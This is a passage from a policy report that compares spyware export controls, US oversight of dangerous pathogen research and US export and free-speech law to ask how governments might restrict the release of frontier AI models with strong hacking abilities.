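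The EU tried to close such gaps in 2021 with a "catch-all" control on unlisted surveillance products. A government can tell an exporter that a product needs a licence because the buyer may use it for repression, much as the US Commerce Department does with an "is-informed" letter. When Bromley and Maletta wrote, there were no reports that any member state had done so. A rule based on how a product may be used covers more products than a list does, but it achieves little if officials lack the evidence or the will to use it.

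### NSO Group and the spyware market

In November 2021 the United States put four companies on its Entity List, including NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on the list, so a listing restricts a company's purchases but not its sales. The stated reason was that the companies had supplied tools for gaining unauthorised access to computers. The government was judging conduct, so it did not have to define a dangerous level of capability, but such conduct comes to light only after it has harmed someone.

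The listing did not end the trade. Bromley and Maletta still described NSO as a producer in 2025, and they counted 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, including 11 in Israel. In November 2026 the French foreign ministry said that any actor could now buy the means to break into a phone "off the shelf" (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The ministry was promoting new guidelines at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. A count of companies also does not measure their revenue, and the listing may well have hurt NSO's sales.

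It is unclear how many companies moved abroad to escape the controls. *Whose Politics?* (Wagner, 2021) discusses "export control havens", and the structure of the industry would make moving easy. When the United States listed Intellexa and the related company Cytrox in 2023, it had to name separate entities in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary. It can also be hard to tell which government approved a sale. NSO's owner once said that the company had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both countries denied granting them.

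Brokers and resellers make the trade even harder to follow. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), a think-tank study of the spyware market, traced links among 435 entities in 42 countries. Its follow-up, *Mythical Beasts* (2026), identifies the opacity of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. Vetting the first buyer achieves little if that buyer can quietly pass the product on.

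### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on standards for commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, hacking for hire, and the trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. It produced a voluntary code for governments in April 2025. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) lists 27 countries that have endorsed the code, including the United States. Israel and India are not on the list, and together they have 16 of the 43 spyware makers in Bromley and Maletta's survey, compared with 15 in all the countries that endorsed the code.

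Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, firms should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor who can use their tools, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, and firms face no penalties for ignoring them.

Campaigners had wanted stricter rules. Access Now, a digital-rights group quoted in Starks (2026), *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, had argued for mandatory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable its product. Security researchers worry that the rules will be too strict. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins on governance of hacking tools* warns that the code's references to "researcher controls"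 could lead to restrictive licensing, which would revive the argument of 2015.

*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a technology industry group, found little evidence that any country had changed its behaviour after signing the code. Evidence may be scarce partly because nobody is keeping track. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that countries are taking national measures but have no clear way to report them.

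### Defining a model by what it can do

The drafters of the 2013 controls had an easier job than anyone writing a similar rule for AI. They were targeting products that companies build specifically for police and intelligence agencies, and they limited the entry to "specially designed" tools, but it still covered a large part of the defensive security trade. An AI rule that kept the words "specially designed" would probably miss frontier models, because they are not specially designed for attack. A rule based only on what a model can do would restrict a product that most customers use for ordinary work.

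Lawmakers would also have less time to correct mistakes in controls on AI models. The exemptions for defenders in the hacking-tool controls took four years to negotiate, whereas the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. If lawmakers wait for defenders to complain before adding exemptions, the restricted capability may be freely available before the exemptions take effect. Lawmakers could instead start with the 2017 exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and add one for testing a system with its owner's permission.

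ACE judges the recipient and the purpose, an approach that suits closed models and resembles how trusted access programmes already work. A developer can see what its customers ask for and can cut them off, which the exporter of an ordinary software tool often can't. But a request alone is weak evidence of purpose. As Anthropic described it, the Fable 5 jailbreak was a request that a defender might also make. Developers therefore have to know something about who is asking, and they can't find that out with an open-weight model.

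## What did oversight of dangerous pathogen research achieve?

Biologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to study it, and may not know how dangerous it will be until they have made it. AI developers face a similar problem when they discover how well a model can hack only after training it. From 2012 the US government tried a series of rules for this kind of virus research, ending in July 2026 with a ban on federal funding. The rules delayed or stopped some projects, but the government has published so little about its reviews that outsiders can't tell how many of those reviews made research safer. Most of the rules covered only government-funded work, and similar rules for AI would miss nearly every frontier developer.

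### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

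US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, to review both papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. The board had no legal power over the journals, but they held off publishing anyway, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. In January 2012 the lead authors and their colleagues, 39 researchers in all, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

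The board wanted scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the missing details to have access to them, but nobody had a way to arrange this. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was able and willing to decide who qualified, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers everywhere. The editor of *Science* said that without a way to provide this access, the journal would publish in full by default.

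At the end of March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions of the papers and new information, including a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods and results after some further clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm soon, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation on influenza. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly. They also doubted the benefit to surveillance, because existing systems could not detect a new strain in real time.

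The two groups disagreed about the facts as well as the balance of risks. The majority did not think Fouchier's virus was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but the minority thought it probably was. Both groups agreed that governments should consider such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law written for the purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the European Union's export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which list H5N1 and treat sending technical information outside the EU as an export. *Science* is an American journal, so the government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send it his manuscript. He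 faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent it without one. Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017) describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a paper to an international journal.

Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence on 27 April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The ESV (2015), a society of European virologists, blamed the licence for the seven-week gap, although the US board's requests for changes may also have taken time. The Dutch government could delay only Fouchier's paper, and by the time it came out, anyone could read about Kawaoka's comparable result from Wisconsin.

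Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. It argued that the work fell under the EU regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court rejected both arguments. It found that developing an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also found that the results went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish them as a sign that they were new. On that reasoning, the public-domain exemption would rarely protect a discovery, because journals publish discoveries for being new.

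In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the government had been right. Fouchier had already received his licence, so the court found that he had suffered no harm and had no case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists still generally believed they needed a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement in court would have to sue before applying for a licence, and might wait years to publish.

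Enemark objects mainly that, under the regulation, the government could only block the paper or let everyone read it. He proposes a licence to send results to named recipients, which is close to what AI developers now call trusted access.

### From a list to an expected result

The US rules differ in what brings a project under review, and in what the government can do about it.

| Rule | Trigger | Lever |
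|---|---|---|
| Select agent programme | A laboratory holds an organism or toxin on an official list | Licence to possess |
| 2012 policy | One of 15 listed agents, combined with one of seven listed effects | Federal funding |
| 2013 framework | Work expected to let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Health department funding |
| October 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | Federal funding |
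| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Health department funding |
| May 2024 policy | Dual-use research of concern, or work on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Federal funding |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Federal funding, suspended |
| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent and any of seven outcomes, if society could suffer serious harm | Federal funding, banned |

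The select agent programme is the oldest of these rules and the only one that applies regardless of who funds the research. Laboratories must register before holding a listed agent, and federal inspectors visit them. The programme already covered the H5N1 projects, and the NSABB found that both teams had worked in suitably secure conditions. The programme controls who can hold a known pathogen, but it was not designed to decide whether anyone should create a more dangerous one.

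The government released the 2012 policy a day before the NSABB announced its reversal. The policy revived a 2007 proposal from the board that had waited more than four years for an official response, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. Epstein writes that the policy would have caught the H5N1 projects when they were first proposed. But the policy held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller risks.

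Under the 2013 framework, research that could make H5N1 transmissible between mammals had to meet seven conditions before the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, would fund it. One was that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a virus would never arise naturally, preparing for it has little value, and the research itself becomes the most likely cause of an outbreak. The 2024 policy dropped this principle, which he sees as a serious omission.

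Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved the kind of research the government then paused, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made mistakes. The pause allowed exceptions for work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

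"Gain-of-function" originally meant any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such experiments are harmless. Officials later began using the term for just the dangerous ones, and Epstein says the ambiguity complicated the debate for the next decade.

### The ban of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, under which agencies suspended funding for potentially dangerous research and began work on a new policy. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) came out more than 14 months later. It replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies but left the select agent rules unchanged.

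The new policy bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit, if the result could seriously harm society. A project that might have such an outcome can get funding only if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban.

The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal raises these concerns. If it does, a committee at the university or company helps assess the risks and benefits. The independent body then reviews any such proposal that an agency wants to fund, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concerns. If researchers unexpectedly get a result that may fall under the ban, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current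 funding and be barred from federal life-science funds for up to five years.

The policy's wording leaves a lot to judgement. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A footnote to the definition of banned research also says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against possible harm. Two reviewers who agree on what a vaccine project would produce could therefore disagree about whether it is forbidden. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

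Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in place until agencies issue the guidance and set up the review process.

### How many projects the rules affected

HHS reviewed only three proposals under its framework between 2017 and January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. NIH had referred all three. This could mean that few scientists proposed work covered by the framework, that the prospect of review deterred them, or that NIH missed proposals it should have referred.

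Auditors had reason to suspect the third explanation. Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but HHS had not defined the phrase. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, recommended writing a standard for the phrase. The audit also found the policy unclear on how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. The NSABB's own review reached similar conclusions, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight. The group also reports that NIH referred few projects and that the reviewers deliberated in secret.

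Three years later, GAO found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed the risks and benefits, or how many projects involved these pathogens. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate what share of risky projects the department reviewed, let alone how many it made safer.

The 2025 order affected many more projects than the 2017 framework. Agencies paused 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, and Huxiu reported in September 2026 that all 40 were still on hold. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent lab-made pandemics. The higher number of affected projects is not evidence that the order removed more risk.

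### Lost research or late review?

Many microbiologists think the restrictions do more harm than good. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 ban "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, according to an article on Huxiu.

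*Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues more specifically that cautious officials and public hostility deter research on the forms a virus could easily evolve into. Judging whether a virus could cause a pandemic requires this research. These may be the studies that health agencies most need when a new strain is spreading, as H5N1 was in American cattle.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to practical results. Supporters can reply that basic knowledge often takes decades to produce such results, and that a vaccine rarely depends on one experiment.

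Other critics wanted earlier and stricter review. In 2014 a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged governments to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been objectively assessed. Lipsitch and a colleague estimated a nearly 20% chance of at least one accidental infection over ten years. An infected laboratory worker would not necessarily start a pandemic, but the possible death toll is so large that even a small chance matters.

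A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was essential and that people could do it safely. It also argued that risks and benefits are hard to assess because results are often unexpected. This is a fair objection to demanding a precise calculation, but if researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, they also can't promise that the result will be safe.

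Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen knew of nobody who had accused him of breaking a rule. But the rules he had followed were about keeping a virus inside the laboratory. Officials had given much less thought to what should happen to the information, and he had already announced his first results in Malta by the time they considered it.

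### Which trigger suits an AI model?

A list is the easiest trigger to apply, because a laboratory knows whether it holds anthrax. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 worked like a list with two entries, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a list of AI models goes out of date sooner than a list of pathogens, because rivals can catch up with a named model in months, while anthrax stays dangerous for decades. A list also can't include a model that nobody has tested yet.

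Regulators could instead target a type of experiment, such as training a model specifically to write exploits. Such a rule might be useful against people who add this training to an open-weight model. But it would have missed Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, according to Anthropic.

A trigger based on expected results would have applied to Mythos Preview if Anthropic had predicted its abilities. AI developers may be able to predict results better than virologists, since each model usually builds on the last and testers have tracked cyber capability for years. A company whose current model can take over a simulated network should expect the next one to do so too. But the trigger would soon cover every new frontier model, so it would not help officials choose which ones to restrict. It would be more useful for deciding which models need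 secure facilities and testing during training.

The decision about release could then depend on what the finished model can do. Testing this is easier for an AI model than for a virus. The NSABB's members couldn't settle their disagreement by testing Fouchier's virus on people, but testers can run a model against a simulated network as often as their budget allows.

The most useful part of the 2026 pathogen policy for AI may be the duty to stop and report an unexpected result. An equivalent rule would require a developer to notify the government within a day if a model crossed a capability threshold during training. Under the White House framework of August 2026, by contrast, officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. Earlier reporting would depend on developers testing their models regularly and reporting honestly, so random audits would be worth copying too.

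### Which lever would work on an AI company?

Funding is the weakest lever for AI because private investors pay for most frontier models. A university that lost federal life-science money for five years might have to close laboratories, so the government can use that money to influence even privately funded work on the same campus. Under the 2026 policy, institutions with federal grants must report such work each year. AI companies sell to the government but depend on it much less. Anthropic, for instance, chose to fight its "supply chain risk" label in court.

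Even in biology, rules attached to research funding don't cover many of the people who could cause harm. A new US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA applies only to federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it further.

Controlling publication is more promising for AI, at least for closed models. The NSABB's first plan failed because nobody could give the details to the right scientists while keeping them from everyone else. The developer of a closed model can come close to this kind of selective sharing through trusted access, but publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, much as publishing Fouchier's paper in full did with its details.

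One country's control over publication will still do little if a comparable result appears elsewhere. Fouchier argued that his paper would add no risk because his methods were already widely published. Enemark answers that collecting scattered information in one clear account makes it easier to use. Both points apply to open-weight models, since a new model may add little to what experts can do with existing tools but may still make the same attacks much easier for everyone else.

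A licence to possess is the only one of these controls that already covers privately funded pathogen research. An AI version would require a company to register before holding the weights of a model above a capability threshold, and to let inspectors check its security. This should be easier to run than the select agent programme, because only a few companies train frontier models. It would also cover the period before release, when someone could steal the weights or staff could misuse them. But once a developer published the weights, anyone could hold a copy, so the licence would have to restrict publication too.

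## Does existing US law allow the government to block a release?

Existing law probably lets the US government stop an American developer from sending a model's unpublished weights abroad. The government's power to stop foreigners from using a model over the internet is doubtful, and it has no clear power to keep a model from the American public. Courts have not settled these points, because the government withdrew its June 2026 order against Anthropic before a judge ruled on it.

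### The Export Control Reform Act

The June order was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike earlier export-control laws, the act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

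Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not a Canadian with permanent residence.

Both sides can cite the act's statement of policy. One purpose of the controls is to keep items away from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure, which fits a model that can take over a network. But Congress also declared that one country's controls generally work less well when buyers can get the item elsewhere, and that the system must be transparent and predictable.

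A company would struggle to win a case on those principles alone. Congress exempted most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from the ordinary statutes on public comment and judicial review, so a company can't rely on the usual argument that an agency acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic applied to all foreigners worldwide.

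In July the Commerce Department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, defended sending the letter without interagency review. According to S&P Global, he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that Commerce doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. He may be right about these letters in general, but that doesn't settle whether Commerce had met the conditions in the provisions Lutnick cited.

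### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", such as telling a company that it needs a licence. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period.

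Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old when the letter arrived, so there had been no time for a comment period on them. Commerce would have to show that an earlier finding about a broader category covered them, or argue that interim controls can come before identification. The second argument is difficult because the wording presents interim controls as one way to control technology that the government has already identified. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

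The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, requires no such identification. Commerce can apply it to any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict all foreigners regardless of country or purpose.

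Commerce could reply that diversion often runs through third countries, and that someone in an allied country can easily share an account with someone in China. This is a reasonable argument for a broad control on users abroad, but a much weaker one for a control on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could supervise.

### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only if there is an export, re-export or transfer. Someone in Paris who queries a closed model receives an answer, but not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives three reasons to doubt that this exchange releases the model's technology.

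In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A user who could in theory learn something about a model's design from its answers has only potential access.

Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on for years and were still on the department's website in June. Under this interpretation, a foreigner who runs a program on an American server without receiving a copy has not imported the program. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

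The essay's third reason is an analogy with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On this analogy, if sharing object code does not release the source code, giving someone access to a model should not count as releasing the model just because they might learn something about it from its answers.

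Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied some of its models' abilities by sending them huge numbers of questions. A rival who does this gets a model of its own, which is more than a service. The object-code analogy only partly answers this argument, because distillation is a proven way of copying, while reverse engineering is often impractical. But because distillation takes so many questions, it might justify requiring a licence for a customer who sends millions of them, and it does little to show that one conversation is an export.

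Under another theory, the controlled technology is the model's answers rather than the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that software for cyberattacks can be such an item. If a model explains to a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation could itself be controlled technology. It would then clearly have been released, since the user has the text.

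This theory would support restricting some answers, but foreigners also use Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as summarising contracts. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein regards this factual question as the central dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter restricted the models by name without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Commerce also said that "potential access" was not a release, and answers that the model has not yet written look like potential access.

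For ordinary conversations, the argument that access is not an export seems stronger. Commerce has a better basis for restricting foreign military intelligence services, because the 2018 act separately requires the president to control Americans' activities relating to them, whether or not anything is exported. Commerce could plausibly forbid Anthropic from serving such an agency, but not from serving everyone in France.

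### Control over the weights

Weights are a much easier case, because sending the file to another country is an export in the ordinary sense. Giving a copy to a foreign employee in the United States is probably also a release of technology. But the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would not affect the public. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that those staff may include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

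Commerce already has a rule on weights that it does not enforce. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 under President Biden, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Under President Trump, Commerce announced only that it would stop enforcing the rule and begin rescinding it, although Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe the administration as having rescinded it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found in May that the rule was still legally in effect. If that remains true, Commerce could in principle resume enforcing this published rule instead of creating a new control on weights by letter.

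### Why open-weight models largely escape

The export regulations exclude software that its makers have published widely. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion, but the argument seems weak for a closed model like Fable 5, because the public could use it but not obtain a copy.

The exclusion fits open-weight models far better. Once anyone can download the weights, nobody needs a licence to send them to a customer in Beijing. Export law therefore gives the government least power over open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. It also gives the government no direct power over whether a Chinese developer working in China releases a model.

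An American open-weight model is more exposed to government restrictions before its release, while the weights are unpublished. Commerce could send the developer a letter the day before a planned upload. The developer would reply that uploading the weights is the kind of publication the exclusion is meant to protect. Commerce could narrow the exclusion, which is part of its own regulations, and the government did put special conditions on published encryption code. But a rule that requires permission to publish invites a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

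Congress has also set a limit that Commerce can't change. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review treats the export-control system as having no such limit. But an exception in section 4817 stops Commerce from using that section to control technology the amendment protects. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a model's weights or its answers as informational materials. If it did, Lutnick would have lost section 4817 as one of his two grounds, but the exception would not affect the other, section 744.22.

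### Three lawsuits over encryption

The closest precedents on free speech are three lawsuits over the encryption controls of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on it. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that courts could not properly review refusals. Their decision covered source code, which programmers read, but not object code. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the court never issued a replacement.

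The State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed at the back, but it classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition. A federal judge upheld that classification in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating it because of what it could do on a computer, not because of any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over encryption exports, so the ruling never received a full review.

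Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him, but in 2000 an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the government's new, looser rules.

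*Junger* remains binding in the four states the court covers. *Bernstein* is not binding, though judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. The Supreme Court decided none of the three cases and has never ruled on how far the government can restrict the publication of code.

### Are weights and answers speech?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train a model, but not the weights that training produces. Engineers discuss algorithms and teach them in universities, but nobody discusses the individual values of a trillion parameters. Weights are instructions to a machine, so they are more like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel left unprotected.

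This is plausible, but the distinction is less clear than it seems. Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a university that releases weights with a paper is communicating with other scientists. A court might treat that release more like Bernstein's than like a commercial one.

Comparing weights to object code could also create a problem for the government. Under the export regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, so if weights are object code under both bodies of law, the government gains power over their publication but loses a way to control foreign employees' access to them. A court could avoid this result because the two bodies of law use different definitions, but government lawyers would have to explain why weights are object code under one and technology under the other.

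The First Amendment probably protects a model's answers more strongly than its weights. Mark and Scher argue that people use models to express themselves, and that the amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the right of Americans to receive communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on releasing a model might stop some attacks, but it would also prevent a great deal of lawful writing and reading.

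However, judges since *Bernstein* have often let the government regulate what software does. Mark and Scher cite decisions that upheld limits on tools for bypassing copy protection and allowed the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors. A working exploit is more like these programs than like an essay, so a rule aimed at exploits has a better chance of surviving in court than one that restricts everything a model can write.

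### Could an approval rule survive?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and lost. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that the government can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

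In 1979, the government persuaded a district judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. The government could likewise end up abandoning a case against the release of an AI model if a foreign developer published an equivalent model while the case was in progress.

Licensing schemes can face an easier test. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for:

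- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a chance to challenge the decision in court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

Mark and Scher believe an approval law for AI with these safeguards could survive even if models are speech. Courts might not demand all four safeguards if the law restricted models regardless of the ideas they express. If courts treated the law as a restriction on content, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test too. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

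Both authors work for organisations concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, and they say openly that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest. They also wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, which makes *Bernstein* look like a closer precedent for AI hacking than it is. Still, their main conclusion seems right for a gate based on cyber-offence capability. A test of whether a model can take over a network doesn't depend on the opinions the model expresses, and the evidence of danger is much stronger now than when they wrote in September 2025.

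Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project gives weaker support for blocking the release of open weights. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to work directly with designated terrorist groups, and the Supreme Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. A developer who publishes weights is addressing the general public, most of whom do not intend to attack anyone.

The June letter would do badly under Mark and Scher's test. Commerce had published no standard for deciding which models were too dangerous, Congress had closed the usual route to court, and Anthropic had to apply for permission instead of waiting for the government to prove its case. The *Bernstein* panel found similar defects in the encryption rules. The letter's defects would matter only if a court first decided that it restricted speech.

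### Emergency powers, production powers and contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud-based services to Russia, so it covers remote access more clearly than export law does. But the Berman Amendment applies to it directly. Harvard Law Review also doubts that an existing emergency order on information technology would fit, because that order concerns foreign products coming into the United States. The act is also a poor basis for stopping an American company from serving Americans, because its powers concern foreign dealings.

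The Defense Production Act does apply to domestic companies, but it mostly helps the government get things made. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts, finance production of critical goods and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require information on AI testing, in an order that President Trump later rescinded. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that even the power to collect information does not clearly cover forcing a company to hand over a model. It is even harder to see how the act could block a release.

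The government can also refuse to buy from a developer, which is a serious threat to a company with large federal contracts. But there are limits on using contracts as punishment. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in a case over free speech, due process and the Pentagon's powers under procurement law. Her *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) does not require the military to use Anthropic's models. A separate case about another procurement rule was still pending in Washington when Fortune (2026) reported the decision.

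### The major questions doctrine

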